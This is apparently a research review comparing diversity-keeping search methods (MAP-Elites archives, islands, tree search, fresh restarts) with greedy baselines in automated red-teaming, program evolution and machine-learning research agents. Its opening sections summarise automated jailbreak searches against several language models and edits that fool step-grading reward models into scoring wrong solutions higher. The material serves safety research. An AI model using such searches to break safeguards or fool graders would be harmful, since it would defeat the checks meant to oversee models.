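*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares MAP-Elites with several existing attack methods, giving each 15,000 queries. Its grid sorts prompts into 625 cells by how indirect they are and how much authority the writer claims. One language model rates prompts on both features, and two others score the harm. Against Llama 3 8B, every method found an attack with the maximum score, but MAP-Elites found failures in 370 cells and PAIR in 291. Against GPT-OSS-20B, the counts were 146 and 73, although PAIR had filled far more cells overall. No method succeeded against GPT-5-Mini. The results need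 some caution, because GCG, another attack method, is listed as finding failures in 173 cells on Llama 3 but with coverage equal to only 45 cells.

An archive helps less when the grid is small. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for faults in models that grade each step of a mathematical solution. They looked for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its grade, and sorted these edits into 25 cells by type and size. With 45 evaluations per solution, MAP-Elites found faults in 40 per cent of the cells, compared with 12 per cent for a search for the single worst edit. Random edits and a plain pass through the whole grid each found faults in 48 per cent.

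Variety didn't improve the repair either. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned a grading model on faults from the archive, and attacks then succeeded on two to four of 54 test problems, down from eight. Fine-tuning on random faults, or on only the strongest ones, reduced that to two. All the faults used for the repair were of one type, padding with confident checking steps, so there was little variety to benefit from. Shihab and Afrin also show that high coverage doesn't guarantee safety. In a simulated grid where they repaired every fault they found, 96 per cent coverage still left a fault 62 per cent as severe as the original worst.

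The most recent of these comparisons does find stronger attacks. Shelar and Desell ran an ordinary evolutionary search and four versions that chose parents from groups of similar prompts, with 2,000 evaluations and ten runs each. The median score of the 50 best prompts was 0.60 for the ordinary search and between 0.63 and 0.80 for the others. But one of the two versions that reached 0.80 typically had two groups, with nearly all its grouped prompts in one of them, so keeping many kinds of prompt can't explain its score. The best prompts also became more alike over time in every version.

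### Why finding fixes is different

Testing a prompt takes little compute. A run by Shelar and Desell took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, or 36 seconds per evaluation, whereas each method that an AAR tries takes half an hour to train. Rainbow Teaming could therefore make 32,000 attempts, while a team of AARs makes about 150.

It is also easier to show that an attack works than that a training method does. One harmful answer establishes that the model can fail, and a person can confirm it by reading the answer. A training method has to work in conversations that nobody has tested, so a high test score is much weaker evidence that it works. For example, the same refusal training left attackers with a success rate of 0.3 per cent on one test and 39 per cent on another.

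Finally, red teaming aims to find a variety of failures. A developer who knows how a model fails on fraud still needs to know how it fails on self-harm, so each filled cell is useful in itself. In research on alignment methods, by contrast, a second, weaker fix for sycophancy is much less useful to someone who already has a good one.

Archives of failures could still help researchers choose between fixes. A fresh red-teaming search against the model each leading method produced would be a harder test than the unseen benchmark Chen and colleagues used, because the search adapts to that model. It would also take far more compute than a fixed benchmark, so a team could probably run it only for the few methods at the top of the leaderboard.

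## Evolving programs with language models: archives against simple baselines

Alignment methods consist largely of code, so searches for better programs are a closer precedent than searches for robot gaits or harmful prompts. In a program search, a language model rewrites earlier programs, a computer scores the results, and the harness usually has a mechanism for keeping the programs varied. Gupta and colleagues compared 30 harnesses at a matched budget and found none reliably better than greedy hill-climbing. Two other systems, LEVI and the Darwin Gödel Machine, did clearly better with such a mechanism than without it, but their developers did not compare them with a greedy search.

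### One loop, several places for variety

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the open-source OpenEvolve, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve all run roughly the same loop. The user supplies a problem and a function that scores programs. The harness picks a stored program as the parent and puts it in a prompt, often with a few earlier programs. The language model writes a new version, the scoring function runs it, and the harness stores the new program with its score.

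A standard test is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The program outputs each circle's centre and radius, and the scorer checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63586. A bad packing can't get a high score, so this test has little of the proxy error that is a constant worry with alignment methods.

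OpenEvolve promotes variety in two ways. It runs several parallel searches, called islands, and occasionally copies good programs between them, so that one early success does not take over every search at once. It also sorts programs into a MAP-Elites grid. ShinkaEvolve uses novelty filters, some of which use a language model as the judge, according to Tanveer (2026) in *LEVI*. But Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) complain in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that developers often don't test such components separately or compare the whole system with anything simple.

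### Thirty harnesses, one budget

Gupta and colleagues started from greedy search and added the components of OpenEvolve one at a time. They did the same with TTT-Discover, which treats the history of programs as a tree. They tested the resulting harnesses on circle packing and two other mathematical problems. In the Heilbronn problem, the program places points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. In the autocorrelation problem, it constructs a function that does well on a certain inequality.

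The study used four language models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, making 12 pairs of model and problem. A run had 1,600 attempts with each of the two smallest models, 320 with the 20-billion-parameter model and 160 with the largest. Each harness got five runs per pair, but greedy search got 30 or 100 to show how much its results vary by chance. The study took more than 3.1 million attempts in total.

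To compare a harness with greedy search across all 12 pairs, the researchers took the best of its five runs on each pair. They set this against the best of five greedy runs drawn at random from the pool. The harness won the round if it came out ahead on at least seven pairs. The majority-win statistic is the share of rounds it won:

$$\hat{P}(h) = \frac{\text{number of rounds with } W_r(h) \geq 7}{100{,}000}$$

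Here $W_r(h)$ is the number of pairs, out of 12, on which harness $h$ beat the greedy runs drawn for round $r$. A harness exactly as good as greedy search would average about 0.39 instead of 0.5, because six wins out of 12 are not a majority. The statistic also depends heavily on luck in the harness's own five runs per pair, which stay the same in all 100,000 rounds.

Greedy search with 20 per cent random revisiting had the highest value, 0.914. It usually builds on the best program so far, but one time in five it picks a parent at random from all the programs it has tried. The complete OpenEvolve-style search had the lowest, 0.033.

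Gupta and colleagues then pooled each harness's scores with the greedy ones, randomly reassigned them and recalculated the statistic. Only 2.3 per cent of these shuffles did as well as random revisiting (p = 0.023). But there were 30 harnesses. If none were better than greedy search and the tests were independent, at least one would still do this well about half the time. Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, raises the p-value to 0.678, far from significant. The case against OpenEvolve is about equally weak on this measure, since around 2 per cent of the shuffles also scored below 0.033.

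The scores on individual pairs are more informative about the grid. For three of the models, the study includes a search that writes one program at a time and chooses parents with the same settings as OpenEvolve, but has no grid and no islands. These are the average final scores, where higher is better:

| Problem | Model | Greedy | No grid, no islands | OpenEvolve, one island | OpenEvolve, several islands |
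|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.709 | 0.667 | 0.442 | 0.611 |
| Circle packing | Qwen3-4B | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.703 | 0.740 |
| Circle packing | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| Heilbronn | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.107 | 0.209 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Heilbronn | Qwen3-4B | 0.321 | 0.233 | 0.589 | 0.116 |
| Heilbronn | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.830 | 0.918 | 0.652 | 0.892 |
| Autocorrelation | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.914 | 0.894 |
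| Autocorrelation | Qwen3-4B | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Autocorrelation | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.938 |

One-island OpenEvolve had a lower average score than plain greedy search in eight of the nine cases, which is a fairly consistent pattern. In the exception, Qwen3-4B did far better on the Heilbronn problem with one-island OpenEvolve than with greedy search, but its average fell sharply with several islands. Scores on that problem vary a lot from run to run, so five runs are a small sample.

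As Gupta and colleagues describe it, OpenEvolve's grid only adds extra programs to the prompt and does not supply the parents, so this result does not show whether choosing parents from an archive helps. The lower scores may simply come from longer prompts, which could confuse a model with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The study did not test a grid that supplies the parents, which might have done better or worse.

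It does test two simpler ways of varying the parents. Drawing from the 10, 20 or 30 best programs, instead of always taking the best, significantly improved the best of five runs on at most one of the 12 pairs. This fits the suspicion that the top programs on a leaderboard are often versions of one idea. Drawing every parent at random from the full history lowered the average on at least ten pairs. In that respect, these problems look more like Lehman and Stanley's medium maze than their hard one.

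The tree searches from TTT-Discover come closer to the idea of a stepping stone. One of them chooses as parent the program $x$ with the highest value of

$$V(x) = \max_{d \in D(x) \cup \{x\}} S(d) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_p + 1)}{1 + N_x}}$$

where $D(x)$ is the set of descendants of $x$, $N_x$ is how often the search has already built on $x$, $N_p$ is the same count for the parent of $x$, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. A program that scored 0.6 but has a descendant at 0.9 counts as 0.9, plus a bonus that shrinks each time the search builds on it. This rewards parents for their offspring, like the curiosity score in the study of modular robots, and needs no descriptor. Several tree searches ranked near the top, but none was significantly better than greedy search after correction.

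All of this evidence comes from three mathematical problems with exact scores, and from models weaker than the Claude models that AARs run on. The budget is less of an obstacle to applying the evidence to AARs than in the robot studies, because the largest model had 160 attempts per run, close to the 150 or so of an AAR team. With that model, one-island OpenEvolve averaged slightly below greedy search on all three problems.

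### Stopping weak searches early

Since no harness was best everywhere, Gupta and colleagues also tried choosing between harnesses while they ran. A tenth of the way through, a run's best score so far was a poor guide to its final score, with rank correlations between 0 and 0.47. By halfway the correlation was above 0.7 on 11 of the 12 pairs. They therefore started many searches with different harnesses and stopped the weak ones at intervals. In their best schedule, 12 searches run to the quarter mark, five continue to halfway, two to the three-quarter mark and one to the end. The cost is the same as five full runs:

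$$12 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 5 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 5$$

They estimated how this and other strategies would do by resampling the runs they already had.

| How to spend five full runs | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| One harness picked at random, run five times | 82.49 |
| Greedy search, run five times | 84.35 |
| Five harnesses picked at random, run once each | 84.54 |
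| Twelve harnesses, with weak runs stopped early | 85.75 |

Using five different harnesses gained only 0.19 points over greedy search, while stopping weak runs gained another 1.21. The comparison does not include twelve greedy searches with weak runs stopped in the same way, so early stopping might work just as well without varying the harness. Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from a single pair, the smallest model on the Heilbronn problem, where the score rose from 24.5 to 35.1. The average gain over the other 11 pairs was 0.57 points.

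An AAR team could similarly stop the agents whose methods lag behind at the halfway point. This risks ending a good line of research because of a trivial bug, a danger that Wen and colleagues see in evolutionary search generally.

### Baselines that barely search

Gideoni and colleagues tested two methods that never favour a high-scoring program as a parent. Random sampling repeatedly sends the model the same prompt and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model for the next batch with a random selection of the programs that ran without errors. It can restart from scratch after a few batches.

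They compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. The prompts contained as little expert knowledge as possible. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, though its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
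| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
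| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and random sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the expense, so some of these differences may be luck. AlphaEvolve's answer to the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, is far ahead of all the others. This lead is a reason not to conclude that search hardly matters, although a bigger budget or better prompts could also explain it.

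How people had set up the problem did matter. On the uncertainty inequality, all four methods had reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs searched a larger class of functions that was easier to optimize, and then both baselines and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482. This improvement was roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, which had moved the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues demonstrated this on only one problem, and a reformulation won't always be available. But alignment research involves similar choices, such as which parts of training an agent may change, and people make them before any harness starts.

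Expert knowledge in the prompt or starting program can also help or hurt results more than the choice of harness does. ShinkaEvolve found a packing that scored 2.63598 in all three runs that started from a trivial program. When it started from a more sophisticated program that arranged the circles in rings, two of the three runs ended with a worse packing. Adding its developers' original hints about good and bad packings brought all three back to 2.63598. Random sampling of 1,000 programs also reached that score once the prompt included a function for finding the best radii. A comparison of harnesses therefore means little unless all of them get the same hints.

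A second experiment used a task with noisy scores, which are a feature of alignment research but not of circle packing. The task was to design a scaffold for competition mathematics, meaning a program that makes several calls to a language model and combines the answers. The best scaffold from random sampling scored 35.6 per cent during the search but 26.7 per cent when the researchers repeated the same test ten times, so it had won partly by luck. On a fresh set of questions, none of the scaffolds from the ordinary searches did as well as asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer, which scored 28.7 per cent.

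The remedy was to test every scaffold on a few questions and retest the promising ones on more. With this change, random sampling found a scaffold that scored 29.0 per cent on the fresh questions. Archives have the same problem in every cell, because a solution with a lucky score keeps its place until another one beats that score. An archive of alignment methods would need to retest the methods it holds, and each retest would use part of a small budget.

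### LEVI: parents from an archive

LEVI draws its parents from a MAP-Elites archive, which none of the 30 harnesses did. Its descriptor can combine features of the code, such as the number of branches and how deeply loops are nested, with results on individual test cases. A regular grid with six such features and five intervals each would have 15,625 cells, like the grid of walking gaits. LEVI instead places about 50 points in descriptor space and assigns each program to the nearest one. Each resulting cell keeps its best program, and programs with higher scores are more likely to become parents.

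To start the search, a large language model writes four programs, with instructions to use a fundamentally different algorithm for each. A small model then writes 20 variants of each program and makes about 90 per cent of the changes after that. At regular intervals, the large model receives the best programs from three separate regions of the archive and has to propose an approach unlike any of them.

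Tanveer tested LEVI on seven problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions and balancing the load between processors. LEVI beat the best published results on six of them. On most problems it cost $4.50, compared with $15 to $30 for the earlier systems. But those systems used larger models for everything, so much of the saving may come from LEVI's use of small ones.

A fairer comparison gave LEVI and three rivals the same model, 750 evaluations and three runs each. On transaction scheduling, LEVI finished at 67.6 and OpenEvolve at 59.9. On spot scheduling, which involves deciding when to use cheap computers that the owner may take back at any moment, LEVI came close to its final score after about 50 evaluations. OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to get near the same level. Tanveer then removed parts of LEVI, again with three runs per version:

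| Version | Transaction scheduling | Spot scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Full LEVI | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Two simple features as the descriptor | 68.0 | 45.2 |
| No varied starting programs | 62.8 | 42.3 |

The varied starting programs, a form of diverse seeding, mattered most. With LEVI's default settings, these programs and their variants take up the first 84 evaluations. If the spot-scheduling runs used those settings, LEVI had almost reached its final score before it drew any parents from the archive. The version without varied starting programs also omitted the step that fits the archive's cells to the programs, so the table doesn't separate the two effects.

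The descriptor mattered only for spot scheduling, where several kinds of algorithm work well. In transaction scheduling, every program left in the archives belonged to one family, so better features had no different families to separate. The simple descriptor combined code length with OpenEvolve's default diversity measure, which may be one reason OpenEvolve gets little from its grid. Even on spot scheduling, one of the three runs with the simple descriptor reached 49.3, about as good as full LEVI.

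More variety was not always better. Tanveer measured the distance between stored programs using numerical representations of their text. The archives without varied starting programs were the most spread out on both problems, but many of their cells held poor programs, which would not have been clear from coverage alone.

It is less clear whether the periodic requests for a new approach helped. On a load-balancing problem, LEVI averaged 63.9 with these requests and 60.5 with the same two models but no requests. Each average came from three runs and had a standard deviation of 2.7, so the difference could be due to chance. On transaction scheduling, a version that used only the small model did slightly better than full LEVI at the same cost.

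Every version of LEVI kept the archive, and none was compared with a plain greedy search. Greedy search did better than OpenEvolve in most of the comparisons by Gupta and colleagues, so beating OpenEvolve does not show that an archive is better than greedy search. Tanveer also cautions that LEVI saves money on language models but may need more evaluations, which is a poor trade when each evaluation requires hours of model training. Diverse seeding needs fewer attempts than an archive. Four deliberately different starting methods would use less than 3 per cent of an AAR team's 150 attempts, whereas an archive with 50 cells would leave an average of three attempts per cell.

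### The Darwin Gödel Machine with and without its archive

The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has been run with its archive removed. The agent improves by rewriting its own code, while its language model stays the same. Each new version takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The archive has no cells or descriptor, and a version can stay in it however badly it scores. The harness favours parents with high scores and few offspring, so variety comes only from branching.

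After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A version without the archive did worse on both. But that version always modified its most recent self, so one bad change held back every later version, whereas greedy search would have gone back to the best agent so far.

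The SWE-bench run gives a more direct reason to think greedy search would have missed something. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. A strictly greedy search would never have built on either one, because the parent would always have ranked higher. But these drops may be noise, since Zhang and colleagues tested most agents on at most 60 tasks, and at a success rate of 40 per cent the standard error on 60 tasks is about six percentage points. They also did not rerun the search from the higher-scoring parents, which might have led to an equally good agent.

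In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a successor that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. They ran each version five times for 100 rounds, on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing the reward functions that train a simulated robot. On new test cases, the median score for predicting acceptance was 0.710 with the archive and 0.0 without it, and the median for writing reward functions was 0.372 with it and 0.116 without. Both differences were statistically significant.

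The first agent scored zero on papers because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and the typical run without an archive never fixed this. A third version, which kept the archive but could not change how it improved itself, also had a median of zero on papers, so the archive was not enough by itself. The version without an archive again built on its newest agent, however good or bad that agent was. A search that returned to its best agent after every failed change would avoid that handicap without storing a variety of agents, but neither paper includes one.

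## Machine-learning research agents: do varied ideas lead to better results?

Scoring a circle packing takes seconds, and the score is exact. Like an AAR, an agent that does machine-learning research has to choose an approach, write the training code, wait for a model to train and interpret a noisy score. The results of two large studies of such agents seem to conflict on whether variety helps. In one, agents won fewer medals in machine-learning competitions when the researchers prompted them to propose similar ideas. In the other, agents that tried more kinds of solution did no better than the rest, and a greedy agent came very close to first place.

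### Five first drafts

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analyses 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the best model for a given data set. An agent wins a medal if its model would have placed high enough among the human entries. The runs covered six language models and took 264,000 GPU-hours.

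The agents in the study begin with up to five drafts, which are separate first attempts at the task, and then debug and improve them. For each draft, the researchers recorded what type of model the agent planned to train, such as a convolutional network or a set of decision trees. They measured variety as the Shannon entropy of these choices, the same formula the AAR studies use for idea entropy.

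Agents with higher entropy won more medals. But the results fell into two clusters, with three stronger language models (OpenAI's o3 and its two gpt-oss models) in one and three weaker ones in the other. In their first five drafts, the stronger language models planned an average of 3.5 different types of model, while the weaker ones planned 2.8. A stronger language model probably knows more approaches and also writes better code, so this correlation can't show that variety led to more medals.

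The researchers therefore ran an experiment with a single language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks. They used two harnesses, one greedy and one that searches a tree of solutions, and repeated each run ten times. Both harnesses normally encourage variety by showing the agent its earlier drafts, telling it to vary its solutions, and asking for one minimal draft, two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones. In the altered version, they removed the instructions about variety and complexity and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts.

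The altered prompt made the agents' first drafts less varied, as intended. The share of tasks on which those drafts used at most two types of model rose from 40 per cent with the normal prompt to 70 per cent. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with the greedy harness and by 8.4 with the tree search.

### What else the prompt changed

About half of the loss came from two tasks, which involve turning written English and Russian into the words a person would say aloud. Agents with the altered prompt repeatedly tried to use T5, a Google language model, and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they usually had another draft that worked. Over all 22 tasks, the share of attempts that produced any valid entry fell from 98 per cent to 92 per cent with the greedy harness and to 90 per cent with the tree search.

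Variety helped on these tasks by making it more likely that at least one approach worked. Suppose each approach has a 50 per cent chance of working. If an agent's five drafts all use the same approach and succeed or fail together, its chance of a valid entry is still 50 per cent. If they use five unrelated approaches, the chance is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97 per cent. But when each approach has a 95 per cent chance, variety can add at most five percentage points. DeepSeek R1 was much weaker at coding than the models AARs run on, so this benefit should be smaller for AARs. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that as agents improve, variety will instead become useful by helping them explore more of the possible solutions. They add that this is hard to test while so many attempts fail at the coding stage.

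The other half of the loss is harder to explain. The altered prompt also removed the instructions about complexity, which may have made the drafts less ambitious. This could matter because agents in the wider study won more medals when they spent longer on each working solution. Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that changing a prompt can have side effects, and suggest using one language model to propose ideas and another to implement them. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are, and found no effect on medals. This is weak evidence about whether varied ideas help, since more random wording doesn't necessarily lead to different approaches.

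The experiment also only reduced variety below its normal level. It gives good reason not to tell agents to think alike, but it doesn't show that agents with reasonably varied first drafts would gain from more variety. It is even weaker evidence for using an archive, because the prompts changed only what the agents proposed, and the greedy harness still improved whichever draft scored best.

### A greedy agent level with a tree search

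*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under conditions much closer to those of an AAR team. It has 18 research tasks, including defending a model against hidden backdoors, reducing bias and making a language model forget information. Each task starts from a working method that the agent has to improve. An agent gets 100 attempts, and testing one takes at most 40 minutes on a single graphics processor. An AAR team has about 150 attempts of half an hour each.

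Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on every task, for 324 runs in total. All the agents used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same program for running experiments, so they differed mainly in how they chose what to try next. The score is the improvement on held-out test data:

$$s = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r - r_0}{|B - W|}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the result of the agent's method, $r_0$ is the result of the method it started from, and $B$ and $W$ are the best and worst possible results. On one task, for example, the greedy agent raised accuracy from 45 to 73 per cent on average, which gives a score of 0.28.

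That agent, Autoresearch, keeps a change only if it improves the validation score. It averaged 0.192 over the 18 tasks. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of solutions in four stages and keeps a journal of its experiments, averaged 0.193. OpenEvolve, the only agent with a MAP-Elites grid, averaged 0.151.

OpenEvolve's result is weak evidence about archives of alignment methods, for two reasons. Its grid sorted programs by length and how much their text differed, so two unrelated training methods could share a cell. It also took 70 per cent of parents from a list of the best programs, regardless of cell. This fits Gupta and colleagues' account of OpenEvolve better than the one in *GAE*.

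To measure variety, Zou and colleagues converted each version of an agent's code into a list of numbers, grouped similar versions and divided the number of groups by the number of valid attempts. This measure had almost no correlation with the final score (rank correlation 0.012, p = 0.82). OpenEvolve produced the most groups, between six and seven per run on average, but stayed closest to the original method. The greedy agent produced about three groups and moved much further away. Runs that moved further from the original method or concentrated on fewer directions tended to score higher, but both correlations were weak (0.115 and 0.140).

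The near-zero correlation could hide a real link between variety and success within each task, because Zou and colleagues pooled runs from all 18 tasks. Average scores ranged from about 0.01 on one task to about 0.9 on another, so a run's rank mostly reflects its task. Ranking the runs separately for each task would avoid this problem, though with 18 runs per task, only a fairly strong link would show up clearly.

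The unlearning task comes closest to research on alignment methods. The agent has to make a small Llama model forget facts about invented authors without damaging its other knowledge. A statistical test compares the result with a model that never learned those facts, and a tiny p-value means the two are easy to tell apart. The starting method had a p-value of about $10^{-167}$, and the agent's score is the fraction by which it shrinks that exponent.

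On this scale, a high score can still mean failure. The greedy agent's average of 0.896 corresponds to a p-value of about $10^{-17}$, so the test could still easily detect what the model had once learned. The best run scored 0.993, which corresponds to about 0.07, and was the only one to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. It came from AIDE, another tree-search agent, which ranked fifth of six on the task by average score. Average scores and credit for partial progress can therefore both mislead a team that needs one working fix.

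### When improvements are sparse

Zou and colleagues attribute the near-tie between greedy and tree search to differences between tasks. In tasks they call dense in opportunities, many small changes improve the result, so a greedy agent can make steady progress without using attempts on uncertain directions. In sparse tasks, most changes fail and a greedy agent gets stuck, while an agent that keeps several lines of work open has a better chance of finding a change that works.

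They measured density after the experiment, using the agents' own results:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_{k} \text{imp}_k}{\sum_{k} d_k / d_{\max}}$$

Both sums cover only the attempts that beat the original method. $\text{imp}_k$ is the improvement at attempt $k$, $d_k$ is the distance between that attempt's code and the original, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such distance in the run. The nine tasks with the highest values count as dense and the other nine as sparse. The table gives average scores, including those of a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which the researchers built to test their explanation.

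| Agent | How it searches | All 18 tasks | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in stages | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Tree search, repairs failed branches | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | Islands and a MAP-Elites grid | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
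| AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, one after another | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

The greedy agent ranks first on the dense tasks and sixth on the sparse ones, as the explanation predicts. But the formula doesn't measure how often changes succeed, because it leaves out every attempt that failed to beat the original method. Suppose two tasks have 100 attempts each, and all the successful ones lie at the maximum distance. In one task, two attempts succeed and each improves the score by 0.3, so $\phi$ is 0.3 and the task counts as dense. In the other, 90 succeed and each improves the score by 0.02, so $\phi$ is 0.02 and the task counts as sparse. The split mainly separates tasks where agents made large gains from tasks where they made small ones.

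One task, recognizing handwritten digits whose colours are misleading, also accounts for about 60 per cent of the gap between the AI Scientist v2 and the greedy agent across the nine sparse tasks. The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.245 on it, against the greedy agent's 0.067, but its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

AdaptiveSearch works like the greedy agent until 50 attempts in a row bring no meaningful progress. It then creates up to three branches from its best methods so far, and each branch has to start with an idea that works by a different mechanism. It had the best average of the seven agents, but only by 0.015. The researchers designed it after seeing the other agents' results on the same 18 tasks and used data from those runs to set it up, so it still needs a test on new tasks. An AAR team could easily adopt the branching rule, but waiting for 50 failed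 attempts would use up a third of the team's budget.

There is a theoretical argument for the same explanation. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, show that covering more ideas becomes more valuable when many directions look plausible but few are competitive. A simple calculation gives the intuition. If a share $q$ of the plausible directions is competitive, and a team tries $k$ of them at random, the chance that it tries at least one competitive direction is

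$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

| Share of directions that are competitive | Chance with 3 directions | Chance with 10 directions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | 12 points |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 38 points |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 7 points |

Trying more directions helps most in the middle row. When half of the directions are competitive, trying three is nearly always enough to find one, and when only one in a hundred is, even ten will usually include none. Splitting 150 attempts among ten directions would also leave only 15 for each, which may be too few for a competitive direction's score to show that it is competitive.

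Choi and colleagues built a harness on this principle, which groups proposed ideas into clusters by theme, ranks the clusters, and has a language model choose between promising clusters and neglected ones. They tested it on ten research and engineering tasks, split into two groups. It averaged 67.0 per cent on one group and 55.8 per cent on the other, compared with 65.4 and 50.9 for the best rival. The clusters resemble the cells of an archive, but the harness redraws them as new ideas arrive, and no cluster has a guaranteed share of the budget. The harness also checks solutions for cheating and plans how many experiments to run in parallel, so the gain may not come from the clusters.

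### How both studies can be right

The two studies use different kinds of task. On MLE-bench, the agent starts with no solution, so if its only approach fails, it has nothing to submit. On FML-bench, it starts with a method that works, so a failed idea only uses up one of its 100 attempts. Trying varied approaches guards against having nothing to submit. Losing that protection accounted for about half of the medal loss on MLE-bench, but it matters much less on FML-bench.

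The two studies also measured variety at different stages. Audran-Reiss and colleagues looked at the first five drafts, while Zou and colleagues counted groups of similar code over a whole run. An agent with 100 attempts could try five approaches at the start, then spend the other 95 attempts on the best one. It would count as varied in the first study and narrow in the second, and it might perform well in both. The results from LEVI, where varied starting programs mattered more than any other component tested, fit this pattern.

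Research on alignment methods resembles MLE-bench in some ways and FML-bench in others. An AAR starts with a model that works but has a fault, so a failed method leaves the team no worse off. But the scoring rule that Chen and colleagues use gives zero to any method that fails to improve even one benchmark, which could make useful improvements sparse at the start. A team would learn which situation it was in only after trying several methods, which favours a search that can change strategy partway through.

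### Fresh starts without an archive

Interrupting a greedy agent can also make it more varied. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem, and the runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The low-scoring runs stayed behind even with much more computing. The researchers mapped the solutions by having a language model judge which ones took similar approaches. Each run mostly stayed in one region of the map, which they call an "idea basin".

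Their remedy is to start four copies of the agent and continue from the one with the best score. After one third and two thirds of the budget, they start four new copies from the current files, each with an empty chat history, and again keep the best. The researchers compared this method with one long run and with the best of four shorter runs, at equal cost, on 13 research and engineering tasks. Scores in the table are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second column leaves out the two most expensive tasks.

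| Method | 13 tasks | 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | not reported |
| Empty chat history only | not reported | 0.55 |
| Several copies only | not reported | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The combined method had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks. Rescaling every task's results to the same range exaggerates some of the gains. On one task the combined method averaged 72.81 and the single run 72.59, while on another the averages were 57.5 and 23.7. The results are still good evidence that a long run benefits from breadth, and that a team can get breadth without a descriptor or an archive. Each time, the harness keeps the highest-scoring copy and discards the other three, however different they are. Cai and colleagues didn't compare their method with an archive, and an archive for alignment methods would have to beat their method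 to justify the extra work.

Clearing an agent's memory can also make its solutions worse. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents about halfway through their runs and erased their chat history, their notes and the comments in their code. For six of the seven language models tested, the next solution scored 0.04 to 0.15 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the agent kept its memory. This is compatible with the finding of Cai and colleagues, who kept all the files, including any notes, and gave each copy time to make progress. An agent may benefit from forgetting its earlier reasoning, as long as it can still read its results.

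*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) studies a single long run by a greedy agent. It recommends an approach closer to an archive, in which the agent develops a few "parallel champions" with different designs and reserves some attempts for untried directions. The paper presents these recommendations as hypotheses, since one run can't show whether they would have helped.

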